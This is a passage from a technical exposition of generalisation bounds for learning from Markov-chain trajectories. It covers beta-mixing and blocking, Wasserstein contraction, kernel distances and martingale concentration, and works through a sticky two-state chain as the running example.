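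The maximal coupling of the previous section shows why. For each possible past v, it pairs a block W drawn from the conditional distribution given v with a block W* drawn from the unconditional distribution, so that the two agree as often as possible. W* has the same distribution whatever v is, so it is independent of V. Given v, W* differs from W with probability equal to the total variation distance between the two distributions, and averaging this probability over v gives β.

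In the sticky chain, we can set W* equal to W if the chain redraws its state by coin toss at least once in the k steps before the block. Otherwise, we choose the first state of W* by a fresh coin toss. The result differs from the first state of W half the time, so W* differs from W with probability 0.5 × 0.9^k, which is β(k).

Barrera and Gobet (2021), in *Generalization bounds for nonparametric regression with β−mixing samples*, extend the lemma to a whole sequence of blocks V_1, ..., V_m by working backwards. They replace V_m with a copy that is independent of V_1, ..., V_{m−1}. Next they replace V_{m−1} with a copy that is independent of both V_1, ..., V_{m−2} and the new V_m, and so on down to V_2. The copies already made are independent of all the original blocks that remain, so they do not raise the cost of the next replacement. V_1 can stay as it is. Each of the m − 1 replacements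 changes a block with probability at most β(a), so the odd blocks all coincide with independent copies, except with probability at most (m − 1)β(a). (The distance from the last state of one odd block to the first state of the next is really a + 1 steps, so β(a) slightly overstates the cost.)

Any event that depends on the odd blocks is therefore at most (m − 1)β(a) more probable than it would be for independent blocks. This added term does not depend on the number of predictors, because the coupling replaces the data. Yu states the result for expectations. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2016), in *Generalization bounds for non-stationary mixing processes*, point out that it holds as stated only for non-negative functions, since the added term grows with the function's whole range. A probability is the expectation of a function with values 0 and 1, so the correction does not affect the bounds below.

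The empirical risk on the whole trajectory is the average of the empirical risks on the odd and the even blocks. If it is more than ε below the true risk, then so is the empirical risk on the odd blocks or on the even blocks. The failure probability is thus at most twice that for m independent blocks, plus 2(m − 1)β(a).

### Rademacher complexity and the bound for a whole class

For m independent blocks and a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound complete the proof. Infinite classes need a measure of size other than the number of hypotheses. Mohri and Rostamizadeh's *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes* (2008) combined Yu's blocks with Rademacher complexity, which was already a standard measure for independent data.

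Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Draw m independent states Z_1, ..., Z_m from π, and give each a random sign s_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In Mohri and Rostamizadeh's convention, the complexity of the class of losses is

ℜ_m = (2/m) E[ sup |s_1 ℓ_h(Z_1) + ... + s_m ℓ_h(Z_m)| ],

where the supremum runs over all predictors h in the class. In Seldin's example of the students' ID numbers, the class contains every possible assignment of even and odd. Some predictor then errs on exactly the students with a plus sign. The sum is about m/2 and ℜ_m is about 1, which makes the bound useless. For a fixed finite class, ℜ_m shrinks like 1/√m.

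For losses between 0 and 1, Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + ℜ_m + √( ln(2/δ′) / (2m) ), where δ′ = δ − 2(m − 1)β(a).

The theorem requires δ to exceed 2(m − 1)β(a). If losses can be as large as B, the square root is multiplied by B. Because the data are dependent, the bound has m in place of n, and replacing the blocks with independent ones uses up part of the permitted failure probability.

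The proof bounds Φ, the largest amount by which the risk of any predictor exceeds its empirical risk on the independent blocks. Replacing one block changes Φ by at most 1/m, so McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent inputs, gives the square-root term. The expected value of Φ is bounded by symmetrisation, which fails on single correlated states but works here because the blocks are independent. Given a second, independent set of m blocks, the expected value of Φ is at most the expected largest difference between the empirical risks on the two sets. Swapping the i-th block of one set with the i-th block of the other leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the proof can attach a random sign to each difference. Splitting the differences into two sums produces the factor 2. A block's loss is an average over its a positions, and the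 supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema, so the complexity of m blocks is no greater than that of m single independent states.

Computing ℜ_m requires knowing π, so a second theorem in the same paper replaces ℜ_m with an estimate computed from one state in each block of the trajectory. The correction for dependence between blocks doubles to 4(m − 1)β(a), and the last term of the bound becomes 3√(ln(4/δ′)/(2m)).

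### Why 10,000 steps count as 66

For the sticky chain with δ = 0.05, we allow half of δ, 0.025, for replacing the odd blocks with independent ones. Blocks of length a = 74 give 67 odd blocks, and the replacement term 2(m − 1)β(a) is 0.027, which is too large. With a = 75 there are 66 odd blocks, and the term is 0.024. The square-root term in the bound for a single predictor is then 0.18, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would give 0.012 with 10,000 independent examples. The version with estimated complexity needs a = 81, and its last term alone is 0.61.

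The variance calculation gave an effective sample size of 526, eight times as many. One reason for the gap is the length of the blocks. At a lag of 75 steps the correlation is 0.0004, which is negligible for a variance. But all the blocks have to match their copies at once, so β(a) must be as small as 0.025/(2m). Since β shrinks by a factor of e every 9.5 steps, this requires a ≈ 9.5 × ln(m/0.025). The logarithm is about 7.9 here and grows with the length of the trajectory.

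McDiarmid's inequality then counts each long block as one example, because it uses only the fact that the block's average loss lies between 0 and 1. By the variance formula, the average loss over 75 steps is as precise as the average of 4.5 independent draws, so the 66 odd blocks together are equivalent to 298 draws. The rest of the gap, from 298 to 526, arises because the proof controls the odd and even blocks separately and gains no precision from having both, even though both contribute to the empirical risk.

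Poudel's explicit formula for two-state chains gives a block length of 100 steps here. Poudel counts all 100 blocks, but only 50 of them would be separated from each other in Yu's construction.

### Recovering some of the loss

Bernstein's inequality uses the variance of the block averages as well as their range, so averaging within a block can tighten the bound. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) applies the inequality to prediction intervals and allows the odd and even blocks to differ in length, so that the gaps can be shorter than the blocks between them. Even with equal blocks of 75 steps, Bernstein's inequality reduces the sticky chain's margin for one predictor from 0.18 to 0.11. The logarithm remains, however. *Geometric Dictionary Learning of Dynamical Systems with Optimal Transport* (2026) uses the same inequality on odd blocks and obtains an effective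 sample size of order n/ln(n/δ) when β shrinks exponentially.

Barrera and Gobet divide the trajectory into g interleaved sequences, each containing every g-th state, rather than into blocks of consecutive states. They then replace the states within each sequence with independent copies, which adds a total of nβ(g) to the failure probability. The sticky chain requires g = 116, which leaves 86 states per sequence instead of 66 blocks. But the bound must hold for 116 sequences rather than two halves, and the margin for one predictor rises to 0.22.

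Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, use a delay in place of a gap. Their proof imagines a game of n rounds. In round t a player chooses a probability distribution over the predictors and pays the average of ℓ_h(X_t) − R(h) under it. The choice may depend on the states up to time t − d, but not on later ones. The player's regret is their total cost minus the total cost of the predictor ĥ that the learning algorithm selects in the end. That predictor's total cost is n times R̂(ĥ) − R(ĥ), so

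R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ) = regret/n − (player's total cost)/n.

The player cannot do much better than break even, because the choice in each round ignores the d most recent states. Let ψ_d be the most by which the expected loss of any predictor, given everything up to d steps earlier, can fall below its risk. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ) ≤ regret/n + ψ_d + √( 2d ln(1/δ) / n ).

The proof needs only a strategy with a known regret bound, so nobody has to play the game. One such strategy is to run d copies of a standard strategy in turn, each for n/d rounds. The regret term and the square root then behave as they would with n/d independent examples.

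The delay can be much shorter than a block because ψ_d is only added to the margin, whereas the block method multiplies β(a) by the number of blocks, and the product must stay below δ. For the sticky chain, ψ_d is 0.5 × 0.9^d, and a delay of 30 steps gives the smallest margin for one predictor, 0.16. The constant under the square root is four times Hoeffding's, so n/d = 333 overstates the effective sample size.

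The table compares the methods on the sticky chain at 95 per cent confidence, for predictors whose loss depends on a single state. It uses the union bound for the block methods and, for the delayed game, the standard regret bound for exponential weights, a common online strategy.

| Method | Examples counted | Margin, one predictor | Margin, 1,000 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, independent data | 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.022 |
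| Chebyshev, variance-based n_eff | 526 | 0.10 | above 1 |
| Blocks of 75, Hoeffding | 66 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Blocks of 75, Bernstein | 66 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Every 116th state, Hoeffding | 86 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Delay of 30 steps | 333 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

For a single predictor, none of the methods for dependent data beats plain Chebyshev. The blocks are worth the trouble only for larger classes.

Abélès and colleagues describe their condition as weaker than β-mixing because it concerns only the losses in the class and only one direction of error. If dependence affects the losses only slightly, ψ_d is small even when β(d) is large. But the condition is stronger in one way, because it must hold for every possible past, as in φ-mixing. The chain X_{t+1} = 0.5 X_t + noise can therefore violate it at every delay, for example if the predictor errs only near zero.

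### Slow mixing

So far β has shrunk exponentially. If it shrinks only like k^(−r), the block length must grow as a power of n, and the number of blocks grows at best like n^(r/(1+r)). Suppose β(k) = 0.5/k². At n = 10,000 this gives 84 blocks of 59 steps, which is no worse than for the sticky chain. With 100 times as much data, the number of blocks grows by a factor of 66 for the sticky chain but only 22 for the slowly mixing one.

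With Hoeffding's inequality, the blocks give a margin of order n^(−r/(2+2r)), up to lower-order factors, which is n^(−1/3) for r = 2. Abélès and colleagues use a delay instead and obtain a smaller margin, n^(−r/(1+2r)), or n^(−2/5) for r = 2, if ψ_d shrinks at the same rate as β.

### Stationarity, known β and bounded losses

Yu's theorem and Mohri and Rostamizadeh's bound both assume that the process is stationary, which is true of a Markov chain only if its first state is drawn from π. Kuznetsov and Mohri remove this assumption. For a chain that converges to π, they take every a-th state and compare these states with independent draws from π. In the sticky chain, the distribution after a given number of steps is equally far from π whichever state the chain starts in. The margin of 0.22 for every 116th state therefore still holds for either starting state, once the learner has discarded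 the first 116 steps as burn-in.

If the distribution keeps changing, their bound contains an additional term called the discrepancy, which is the largest difference, over predictors in the class, between expected loss at the training times and at the forecast time. It need not shrink as n grows. Kuznetsov and Mohri cite a lower bound by Barve and Long showing that some such penalty is unavoidable, even for independent data whose distribution drifts.

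Having more than one trajectory also helps. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026) studies a reinforcement-learning method on records from many independent subjects. It replaces the blocks with independent blocks that have the same individual distributions. These distributions may differ from block to block, so the argument does not need stationarity. If each subject's whole record forms one block, the blocks are already independent and the replacement adds no error, however slowly the process mixes.

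A more practical objection is that the learner has to know β. Suppose the sticky chain actually switches with probability 0.025 instead of 0.05. At a = 75, the error term for replacing the blocks with independent ones then rises from 0.024 to 1.4, and the guarantee is empty. In *Minimax Optimality and Spectral Routing for Majority-Vote Ensembles under Markov Dependence*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) prove a related result for algorithms that resample their training data in blocks: no block length chosen without regard to the mixing time is optimal for all chains. Empirical risk minimisation is less affected because the block length appears only in the proof. A wrong guess about β invalidates the stated margin but does not change the predictor. A valid margin still requires an upper bound on β, from theory or from the trajectory.

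Boundedness of the loss is the easiest assumption to relax. It is required by Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities but not by the coupling, and it fails for squared error on unbounded data. Kuznetsov and Mohri also give guarantees for unbounded losses. *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* replaces boundedness with a condition on how fast the tails decay. β then enters the bound raised to a power that depends on how many moments the data have. When that power is 1/2, the spacing has to be roughly twice as long to give the same replacement error.

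The method does not work without β-mixing. Kuznetsov and Mohri argue that mixing is necessary for learning. For any algorithm, they construct a stationary process without mixing on which, at arbitrarily large sample sizes, the algorithm's excess risk is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/8. Their process draws one of two examples at the start and repeats it forever, much like the chain that never switches. This proves that some processes without mixing are unlearnable, but not that all are. The chain that switches at every step is not β-mixing either, yet its averages converge faster than those of independent data. The method also gives no bound for chains that contract in Wasserstein distance but never approach π in total variation.

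## Contraction in Wasserstein distance

Total variation distance does not depend on how far apart two states are. The distance between point masses at 0 and 0.001 is 1, and so is the distance between point masses at 0 and 1,000. This is too strict when a learner's loss barely changes between 0 and 0.001. Wasserstein distance accounts for the gap between states.

Let d(x, y) be a distance between states. The Wasserstein distance between distributions p and q is

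W_1(p, q) = min E[d(X, Y)], over all couplings (X, Y) of p and q.

If p is a pile of earth and q a hole of the same volume, a coupling is a plan for filling the hole, and W_1 is the smallest average distance the earth can travel under any such plan. On a line, keeping the earth in order achieves this minimum, so that the lowest tenth of p fills the lowest tenth of q, and so on. The W_1 distance between two normal distributions with the same variance is therefore the distance between their means.

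There is a second formula for the same quantity, called the dual form:

W_1(p, q) = max |E[g(X)] − E[g(Y)]|, over all functions g with |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Such functions are called 1-Lipschitz, and an L-Lipschitz function may change L times as fast. One half of the formula is easy to prove. For any coupling (X, Y) of p and q and any 1-Lipschitz g, the difference between the expectations of g under p and q is at most E|g(X) − g(Y)|, which is at most E[d(X, Y)]. The other half, that some g attains the minimum of E[d(X, Y)] over couplings, is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem. The easy half is the useful one in learning because it implies that the expected values of an L-Lipschitz loss under p and q differ by at most L W_1(p, q).

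Total variation is the special case of Wasserstein distance in which every two different states are at distance 1. The expected distance E[d(X, Y)] is then P(X ≠ Y), and its minimum over couplings is TV(p, q). The 1-Lipschitz functions under this metric are those whose values span at most 1, so they include every loss between 0 and 1, smooth or not.

### The contraction rate

A chain has contraction rate κ if, for all states x and y,

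W_1(P(x, ·), P(y, ·)) ≤ (1 − κ) d(x, y).

We take the largest κ for which this holds. In the 0-or-1 metric, κ is 1 minus the Dobrushin coefficient θ, which is 0.1 for the sticky chain. Joulin and Ollivier point out that we can prove a lower bound on κ with any coupling that brings the next states closer by the required factor, even if it is not the best one.

The rate carries over from single states to distributions by gluing couplings together, a proof given by Ollivier, in *Ricci curvature of Markov chains on metric spaces*. Suppose two copies of the chain have distributions μ and ν. Draw their present states X and Y from the coupling with expected distance W_1(μ, ν). Then draw the next states X′ and Y′ from the best coupling of P(X, ·) and P(Y, ·). Whatever Y was, X′ follows the kernel from X, so it has distribution μP, and Y′ likewise has distribution νP. The expected distance between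 X′ and Y′ is at most 1 − κ times the expected distance between X and Y, so

W_1(μP, νP) ≤ (1 − κ) W_1(μ, ν).

Setting ν = π, which one step leaves unchanged, and repeating the argument t times gives

W_1(μP^t, π) ≤ (1 − κ)^t W_1(μ, π).

If κ is positive and the space is complete, the chain also has exactly one stationary distribution with finite average distances, because a contraction has exactly one fixed point.

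The initial distance, from the starting state x to π, is at most J(x)/κ, where J(x) is the average length of a jump from x. This follows from the triangle inequality, because the distance from x to P(x, ·) is at most J(x) and the distance from P(x, ·) to π is at most 1 − κ times the distance from x to π. For the sticky chain this bound is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, which is the exact distance. Joulin and Ollivier add up the distances along the trajectory to show that, for an L-Lipschitz loss, the starting point biases the empirical risk by at most L/(κn) times the initial distance. For the sticky chain started in state 0, this bound is again 0.0005.

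By the dual form, contraction also smooths functions. If g is L-Lipschitz, then the expected value of g after one step is a (1 − κ)L-Lipschitz function of the current state. On a finite reversible chain, one step multiplies an eigenfunction by its eigenvalue, so every eigenvalue except the top one has absolute value at most 1 − κ, and the absolute spectral gap is at least κ.

### Path coupling and curvature

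Joulin and Ollivier trace contraction in Wasserstein distance to Dobrushin and note that several authors later arrived at it independently. In computer science it became path coupling, which Bubley and Dyer (1997) introduced in *Path coupling*. This technique compares only neighbouring states and is simpler than earlier coupling arguments, which required detailed insight into the combinatorics of each problem.

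A walk on strings of N bits picks a position at random at each step and sets that bit by a fair coin toss. The distance between two strings is the number of positions where they differ. Suppose two copies of the walk start from strings that differ in one position, and both use the same position and the same coin toss at each step. With probability 1/N, the first step picks the position where the strings differ, and they become equal. Otherwise they still differ in that position, so the expected distance after one step is 1 − 1/N.

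For strings x and y that differ in m positions, change x into y one bit at a time, through strings x = x_0, x_1, ..., x_m = y. By the triangle inequality,

W_1(P(x, ·), P(y, ·)) ≤ Σ W_1(P(x_i, ·), P(x_{i+1}, ·)) ≤ (1 − 1/N) m.

So κ is at least 1/N. In this example, using the same position and coin for both strings works just as well when they are far apart, but in harder problems a good coupling may be easy to find only for neighbours.

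The result also bounds the mixing time. Different strings are at least 1 apart, so the probability that two copies differ is at most their expected distance. A fixed string differs from a random one in N/2 positions on average, so after t steps the total variation distance from π is at most (N/2)(1 − 1/N)^t. For N = 100, the chain has 2^100 states, but the bound falls below 1/4 after 528 steps, about twice the true mixing time. The one-step Dobrushin coefficient is 1, as for the walker on the grid, so it gives no bound.

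Ollivier proves that checking contraction for neighbouring states is enough in spaces he calls geodesic, where the distance between any two states equals the total length of some sequence of short steps between them. Connected graphs, with distance counted in edges, and Euclidean space are geodesic. A curved line in the plane with straight-line distance is not, because the straight route leaves the curve.

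Ollivier calls κ curvature. On a sphere, two travellers who set out in parallel from nearby points get closer, while on a plane they stay the same distance apart and on a saddle they separate. Ricci curvature averages this effect over directions of travel. For a walk that jumps to a random point within a small radius on a smooth surface, κ is approximately proportional to the Ricci curvature. A simple random walk on a flat grid has κ = 0.

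### A chain that contracts but never mixes

Sandrić and Šebek illustrate contraction with a chain on the interval from 0 to 1:

X_{t+1} = X_t/2 + χ, where χ is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability.

In binary, each step moves the digits of X_t one place to the right and puts a random digit in front, so 0.101 becomes 0.0101 or 0.1101. The stationary distribution is uniform. If two copies of the chain use the same χ, the distance between them halves. No coupling gives a smaller expected distance, because the means of the next states are |x − y|/2 apart. Therefore κ = 1/2.

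If the chain starts at 0, then after t steps its state is equally likely to be any of the 2^t multiples of 2^(−t) in [0, 1). The optimal transport plan from this distribution to the uniform distribution spreads the mass at each point evenly over the interval of length 2^(−t) to its right. W_1 is therefore half of 2^(−t), which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.0005 after ten steps.

The total variation distance from π is always 1. Every state reachable from 0 is rational, and a uniform draw is irrational with probability 1. The distance is also 1 from an irrational start, because the chain has only 2^t possible states after t steps, and these have total probability zero under π. The mixing time is therefore infinite and β(k) = 1 at every lag, so the blocking method gives no bound.

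The chain does not mix because each state contains a complete record of the past. Deleting the first k digits of X_{t+k} gives X_t exactly. This record matters under total variation however little it changes the value of X_{t+k}, but under W_1 it matters only in proportion to that change, which is at most 2^(−k).

### The price is a Lipschitz loss

Suppose the loss is 1 if the state is rational and 0 otherwise. If the trajectory starts at a rational state, the empirical risk is 1 however long the trajectory is, while the risk under π is 0. Therefore no nontrivial generalisation bound for this chain can cover all bounded losses and all starting points.

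This example needs a start that has probability zero under π, but drawing the start from π does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the loss is the fraction of ones among the first M digits of the state. For k below M, two states k steps apart share M − k of these digits, so their losses have correlation 1 − k/M. The denominator in the variance formula is then M. With M = 1,000, a trajectory of 10,000 steps is equivalent to about ten independent examples. If the loss is instead X_t itself, the correlation is 0.5^k and n_eff is 3,333.

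Sandrić and Šebek rule out such cases by requiring every loss in the class to be L-Lipschitz with the same L. Squared error meets this condition if the labels and predictors are bounded and the predictors have bounded slopes, but the 0-1 loss used in classification generally does not.

A weaker bound still holds for a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 at a single threshold. Replacing the jump with a ramp of width w changes the expected loss under π by at most w/2, because π is uniform here. The ramp has slope 1/w, so moving from π to another distribution μ changes its expected value by at most W_1(μ, π)/w. The best choice of w limits the total error to √(2 W_1(μ, π)). For the chain started at 0, this bound is 0.031 after ten steps, compared with 0.0005 for a 1-Lipschitz loss.

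### Why the labels need a slope below √3

In Sandrić and Šebek's version of the example, the state also includes a label f(X_t), where f is the function to be learned. They measure the distance between two labelled states as the straight-line distance between the points (x, f(x)) and (y, f(y)) in the plane. If two copies share χ, their inputs end up |x − y|/2 apart. If the slope of f is at most s, their labels are at most s|x − y|/2 apart. The new distance is then at most

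(√(1 + s²)/2) |x − y|,

and |x − y| is at most the old distance. This proves contraction if √(1 + s²) is below 2, which means s < √3, with κ at least 1 − √(1 + s²)/2. For s = 1 that is 0.29, and for s = 1.7 only 0.014.

The restriction comes from the choice of metric. The label is a function of the input, so the distance between inputs is also a valid distance between labelled states. Under that distance, κ is 1/2 for every s. The slope of f instead affects the Lipschitz constant of the loss. A loss that is L-Lipschitz in the plane is L√(1 + s²)-Lipschitz in the input, so a slope of 10 makes the constant about ten times larger.

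Sandrić and Šebek's description of the stationary distribution also needs a small correction. They give it as normalised arc length along the graph of f, which is right only if f is equally steep everywhere. In general, it is the distribution of (U, f(U)) with U uniform.

### High dimension

Contraction can also be useful for chains that do mix. An example is the bounded-drift chain of Kachaiev and colleagues, X_{t+1} = b(X_t) + σξ_t, now in d dimensions, with standard normal noise ξ_t and a drift b(x) of length at most aσ. From Doeblin's condition they derive a time scale of approximately exp(a√d + a²/2) for large d. With a = 1 and d = 100, this is exp(10.5), or about 36,000 steps.

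The chain itself mixes much faster. In high dimension the drift can point in many directions, and a single distribution has to fit under all the resulting rows. But any two rows overlap by at least 0.32, as in one dimension, because their overlap depends only on the distance between their means. So θ is at most 0.68, and the mixing time is at most four steps in every dimension.

Comparing pairs of rows in total variation no longer helps if the length of the drift grows with the dimension. Suppose each of 100 coordinates has drift 0.9 sin(x_i), and σ = 1. The means of two rows can then be 18 apart, which leaves an overlap of about 2 × 10^(−19), and the guarantee from θ takes more than 10^18 steps to reach 1/4. But b is 0.9-Lipschitz, so if two copies of the chain share their noise, the distance between them shrinks by at least a tenth at every step, so κ = 0.1 in any dimension.

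This contraction also gives a good bound on the mixing time. After one step with shared noise, the copies are at most 18 apart. After 32 steps, the means of their next states are at most 18 × 0.9^32 = 0.62 apart. At step 33, we replace the shared noise with a maximal coupling. Two normal distributions this close overlap by about 0.76, so the copies merge with at least that probability, and the mixing time is at most 33.

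Contraction in Wasserstein distance does not imply a finite mixing time, nor the reverse. The chain X_{t+1} = 0.5X_t + noise has κ = 0.5 in the usual distance but an infinite mixing time. In one dimension, a chain whose drift jumps from −σ to σ at zero has a mixing time of at most four steps. It does not contract in the usual distance, because two copies started just either side of zero have next states whose means are 2σ apart.

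### When one step does not contract

Some chains converge geometrically but do not contract in a single step. One example is the labelled chain when f is flat near x and has slope 10 near both possible next states. In one step, two labelled states near x move about five times further apart in the plane. If 10 is the steepest slope anywhere, their distance after t steps is at most √101/2^t times the original distance, which is below the original distance from the fourth step on. In *An extension of path coupling and its application to the Glauber dynamics*, Dyer, Goldberg and colleagues (2001) developed a method for following the coupled copies over several steps. They applied it to chains that randomly recolour a graph one vertex at a time.

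Other chains contract only while the copies are far apart. Suppose a computer stores the binary-digit chain to 50 places and drops the last digit at every step. Two adjacent stored numbers can then remain one unit apart, so κ = 0. Ollivier suggests a looser condition for such cases:

W_1(P(x, ·), P(y, ·)) ≤ (1 − κ) d(x, y) + δ.

Repeated steps bring the expected distance between the copies down to about δ/κ. With κ = 1/2 and δ equal to half a unit in the fiftieth binary place, this is about one unit in that place, which is negligible for any reasonable loss. The rounded chain also mixes in total variation, but only after 50 steps, when the last of the original digits is gone.

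Sometimes a better choice of metric restores one-step contraction. Ollivier gives the example of a walk on 0, 1, 2, ... that moves up with probability 1/3 and down with probability 2/3, staying put when a move would take it below 0. Away from 0, two neighbouring copies have next states with means exactly one apart, so κ = 0. But suppose we set the distance between k and k + 1 to (√2)^k instead of 1. If two neighbouring copies share their moves, the expected distance is multiplied by at most

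(2/3)/√2 + √2/3 = 0.943,

so κ is at least 0.057. The initial distance now grows exponentially with the starting point, so the guarantee takes a number of steps proportional to how far out the walk starts. That is the correct order, since the walk drifts back towards 0 at a constant speed.

If the drift has two resting points, the chain cannot contract in the usual distance. For example, b(x) = 2 tanh x equals x at 1.915 and −1.915, and it pulls the state towards whichever of these has the same sign. If two copies start at these points, the means of their next states are as far apart as the starting points, so κ cannot be positive, whatever the amount of noise. With σ = 1 the chain does contract in the 0-or-1 metric, because any two rows overlap by at least 0.045. As the noise shrinks, however, crossings between the two regions become exponentially rare. The chain then increasingly resembles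 a two-state chain that almost never switches, and changing the metric does not make its dependence on the starting region fade any sooner.

Ollivier's treatment of the Ising model of magnetism concerns a similar problem with many variables. The model has N spins, each +1 or −1, which tend to agree with their neighbours, with a strength J that grows as the temperature falls. Each step redraws one spin given its neighbours. Flipping a spin changes the probabilities for a neighbour's redraw by at most tanh J, so if no spin has more than v neighbours,

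κ ≥ (1 − v tanh J)/N.

On a square grid, v is 4 and the bound is positive for J below 0.255. If the grid is infinite, the two magnetised phases, one mostly plus and one mostly minus, appear only above J = 0.44. For J between 0.255 and 0.44, the bound fails to prove contraction even though the two phases do not exist.

### Kernel-induced distances

W_1 compares two distributions using all 1-Lipschitz functions. A kernel-induced distance, also called the maximum mean discrepancy, uses a smaller set of functions. We assign each state x a feature vector φ(x), which may have infinitely many coordinates. The distance between distributions p and q is the length of the difference between their average feature vectors. Equivalently, it is the largest difference in expectation over all functions w·φ(x) with w of length at most 1. We can calculate this distance from the kernel, which is the inner product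 φ(x)·φ(y), without computing the feature vectors.

Kachaiev, Brogat-Motte and colleagues (2026), in *Markov Chain Convergence in Kernel-Induced Geometry*, study how chains converge in these distances. If φ is L-Lipschitz, the kernel distance is at most L times W_1. If no feature vector is longer than M, it is at most 2M times the total variation distance. Geometric convergence in W_1 or total variation therefore carries over to the kernel distance under the corresponding condition. In their example, each step divides the state by 3 and then adds 0 or 2/3 with equal probability. Like the binary-digit chain, this chain stays at total variation distance 1 from π but converges in W_1, and hence in kernel distance when φ is Lipschitz. One-step contraction does not carry over in this way, because the comparison bounds the kernel distance after a step by the W_1 or total variation distance before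 it, not by the earlier kernel distance.

A chain can also contract in a kernel distance but not in W_1. One of the paper's examples moves a point around a circle by a fixed angle plus independent noise. If the noise is uniform over a quarter of the circle, the next-state distributions of two nearby copies are exactly as far apart in W_1 as the copies themselves, so κ = 0. With a kernel built from sine and cosine waves, each step multiplies each wave's component of the difference between two distributions by the corresponding Fourier coefficient of the noise. The largest of these coefficients has absolute value 0.90, so each step multiplies the kernel distance by at most 0.90.

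The paper's main theorem compares π with the empirical distribution of the trajectory, which gives each visited state a weight of 1/n per visit. It assumes that the chain starts in π, has a positive absolute spectral gap γ*, and converges geometrically in the kernel distance at a rate that holds for every starting state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the kernel distance between the two distributions is of order √(ln(4/δ)/(γ*n)), plus a term of order 1/n. The effective sample size in the leading term is γ*n, which is 1,000 for the sticky chain. The speed of convergence in kernel distance affects only the 1/n term. The kernel argument avoids a factor for the size of the class of Lipschitz functions that appears in comparable W_1 bounds.

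Neither the binary-digit chain nor the chain that divides by 3 has a spectral gap, because in both the fraction of ones among the first M random digits has correlation 1 − 1/M from one step to the next, and M can be arbitrarily large. A corollary in the same paper does not require a spectral gap and holds from any starting point. For the binary-digit chain and a Gaussian kernel of width 1, with n = 10,000 and 95 per cent confidence, it gives a margin of 0.029. This margin holds for all the functions w·φ(x) at once, so it covers an infinite class of losses.

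The authors also apply their results to predicting the next state by regularised least squares. For chains that start in π, they obtain an excess risk rate between n^(−1/2) and n^(−1), depending on the smoothness of the target and the size of the feature space. This matches the rate for independent data and improves on the n^(−1/2) of *Learning ergodic dynamical systems from a finite trajectory*. The new result requires a spectral gap and contraction in a kernel-induced distance, whereas the earlier one requires uniform geometric ergodicity in total variation and allows any initial distribution.

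## From contraction to a concentration inequality

Hoeffding's proof turns the expectation of a product into a product of expectations. This step fails on a trajectory because the samples are dependent. The martingale method instead splits the deviation of the empirical risk into terms that may be dependent but each have mean zero given everything before them. Contraction bounds the size of each term.

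In the derivation, the loss is L-Lipschitz, D is the largest distance between two states, and the chain has contraction rate κ > 0. Under the 0-or-1 metric, any loss between 0 and 1 is Lipschitz with L = 1, D is 1, and the sticky chain has κ = 0.1.

### Revealing the trajectory one state at a time

Suppose someone uncovers the trajectory state by state and updates a forecast of the final empirical risk R̂ each time. Write M_t for the change in the forecast when X_t comes to light:

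M_t = E[R̂ | X_1, ..., X_t] − E[R̂ | X_1, ..., X_{t−1}].

The forecast starts at E[R̂] and ends at R̂, so M_1 + ... + M_n = R̂ − E[R̂]. The old forecast is the average of the possible new ones, so each M_t has mean zero given the earlier states, which makes the M_t martingale differences.

To see how far M_t can range, fix the states before time t and compare X_t = x with X_t = y. The earlier losses are the same in both cases, and the losses at time t differ by at most L d(x, y). For the later losses, run one copy of the chain from x and another from y, and couple their next states as well as possible at every step. After k steps the expected distance between the copies is at most (1 − κ)^k d(x, y), so their expected losses differ by at most L times that. The after-effects form a geometric series:

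L d(x, y) [1 + (1 − κ) + (1 − κ)² + ...] = L d(x, y)/κ ≤ LD/κ.

Dividing by n shows that M_t lies in an interval of length LD/(nκ). The position of the interval may depend on the earlier states, but the bound on its length does not.

For the sticky chain and the predictor that errs only in state 1, revealing a 1 instead of a 0 raises the forecast number of errors by ten, except near the end of the trajectory. If the previous state was 0, the forecast falls by 0.5 when the chain stays and rises by 9.5 when it switches. These changes average to zero, since 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.05 × 9.5.

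### The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality

The rest of the proof follows Hoeffding's. Given X_1, ..., X_{n−1}, every term of the sum except M_n is known. Let c = LD/(nκ). Hoeffding's lemma, applied to the distribution of M_n given the past, yields

E[exp(λM_n) | X_1, ..., X_{n−1}] ≤ exp(λ²c²/8).

This bound is the same for every past, so the factor comes out of the expectation. The same step then removes M_{n−1}, and so on down to M_1, which leaves exp(nλ²c²/8). With λ = 4ε/(nc²), the probability that R̂ exceeds its mean by ε or more is at most exp(−2ε²/(nc²)). Substituting for c and adding the other tail gives

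P(|R̂ − E[R̂]| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nκ²ε² / (L²D²)).

This bound is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality applied to a contracting chain. For independent data, κ = 1 and the bound reduces to Hoeffding's inequality for losses with range LD. The effective sample size under this bound is therefore nκ², which is 100 for the sticky chain.

The inequality is centred on E[R̂], which differs from the risk under π by the starting bias. If X_1 has distribution μ, that bias is at most L W_1(μ, π)/(nκ), as the previous section showed. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

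R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + (LD/κ) √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) + L W_1(μ, π)/(nκ).

For the sticky chain started in state 0, with δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.12 and the bias term is 0.0005. The proof does not require reversibility or convergence in total variation, and it holds for any starting point.

### Revealing it in blocks

An effective sample size of 100 is less than a fifth of the 526 obtained from the variance. Part of the loss comes from revealing the states one at a time, because the proof allows the forecast to move across its full range at every step. Its total movement over about 1/κ steps cannot be much more than that range.

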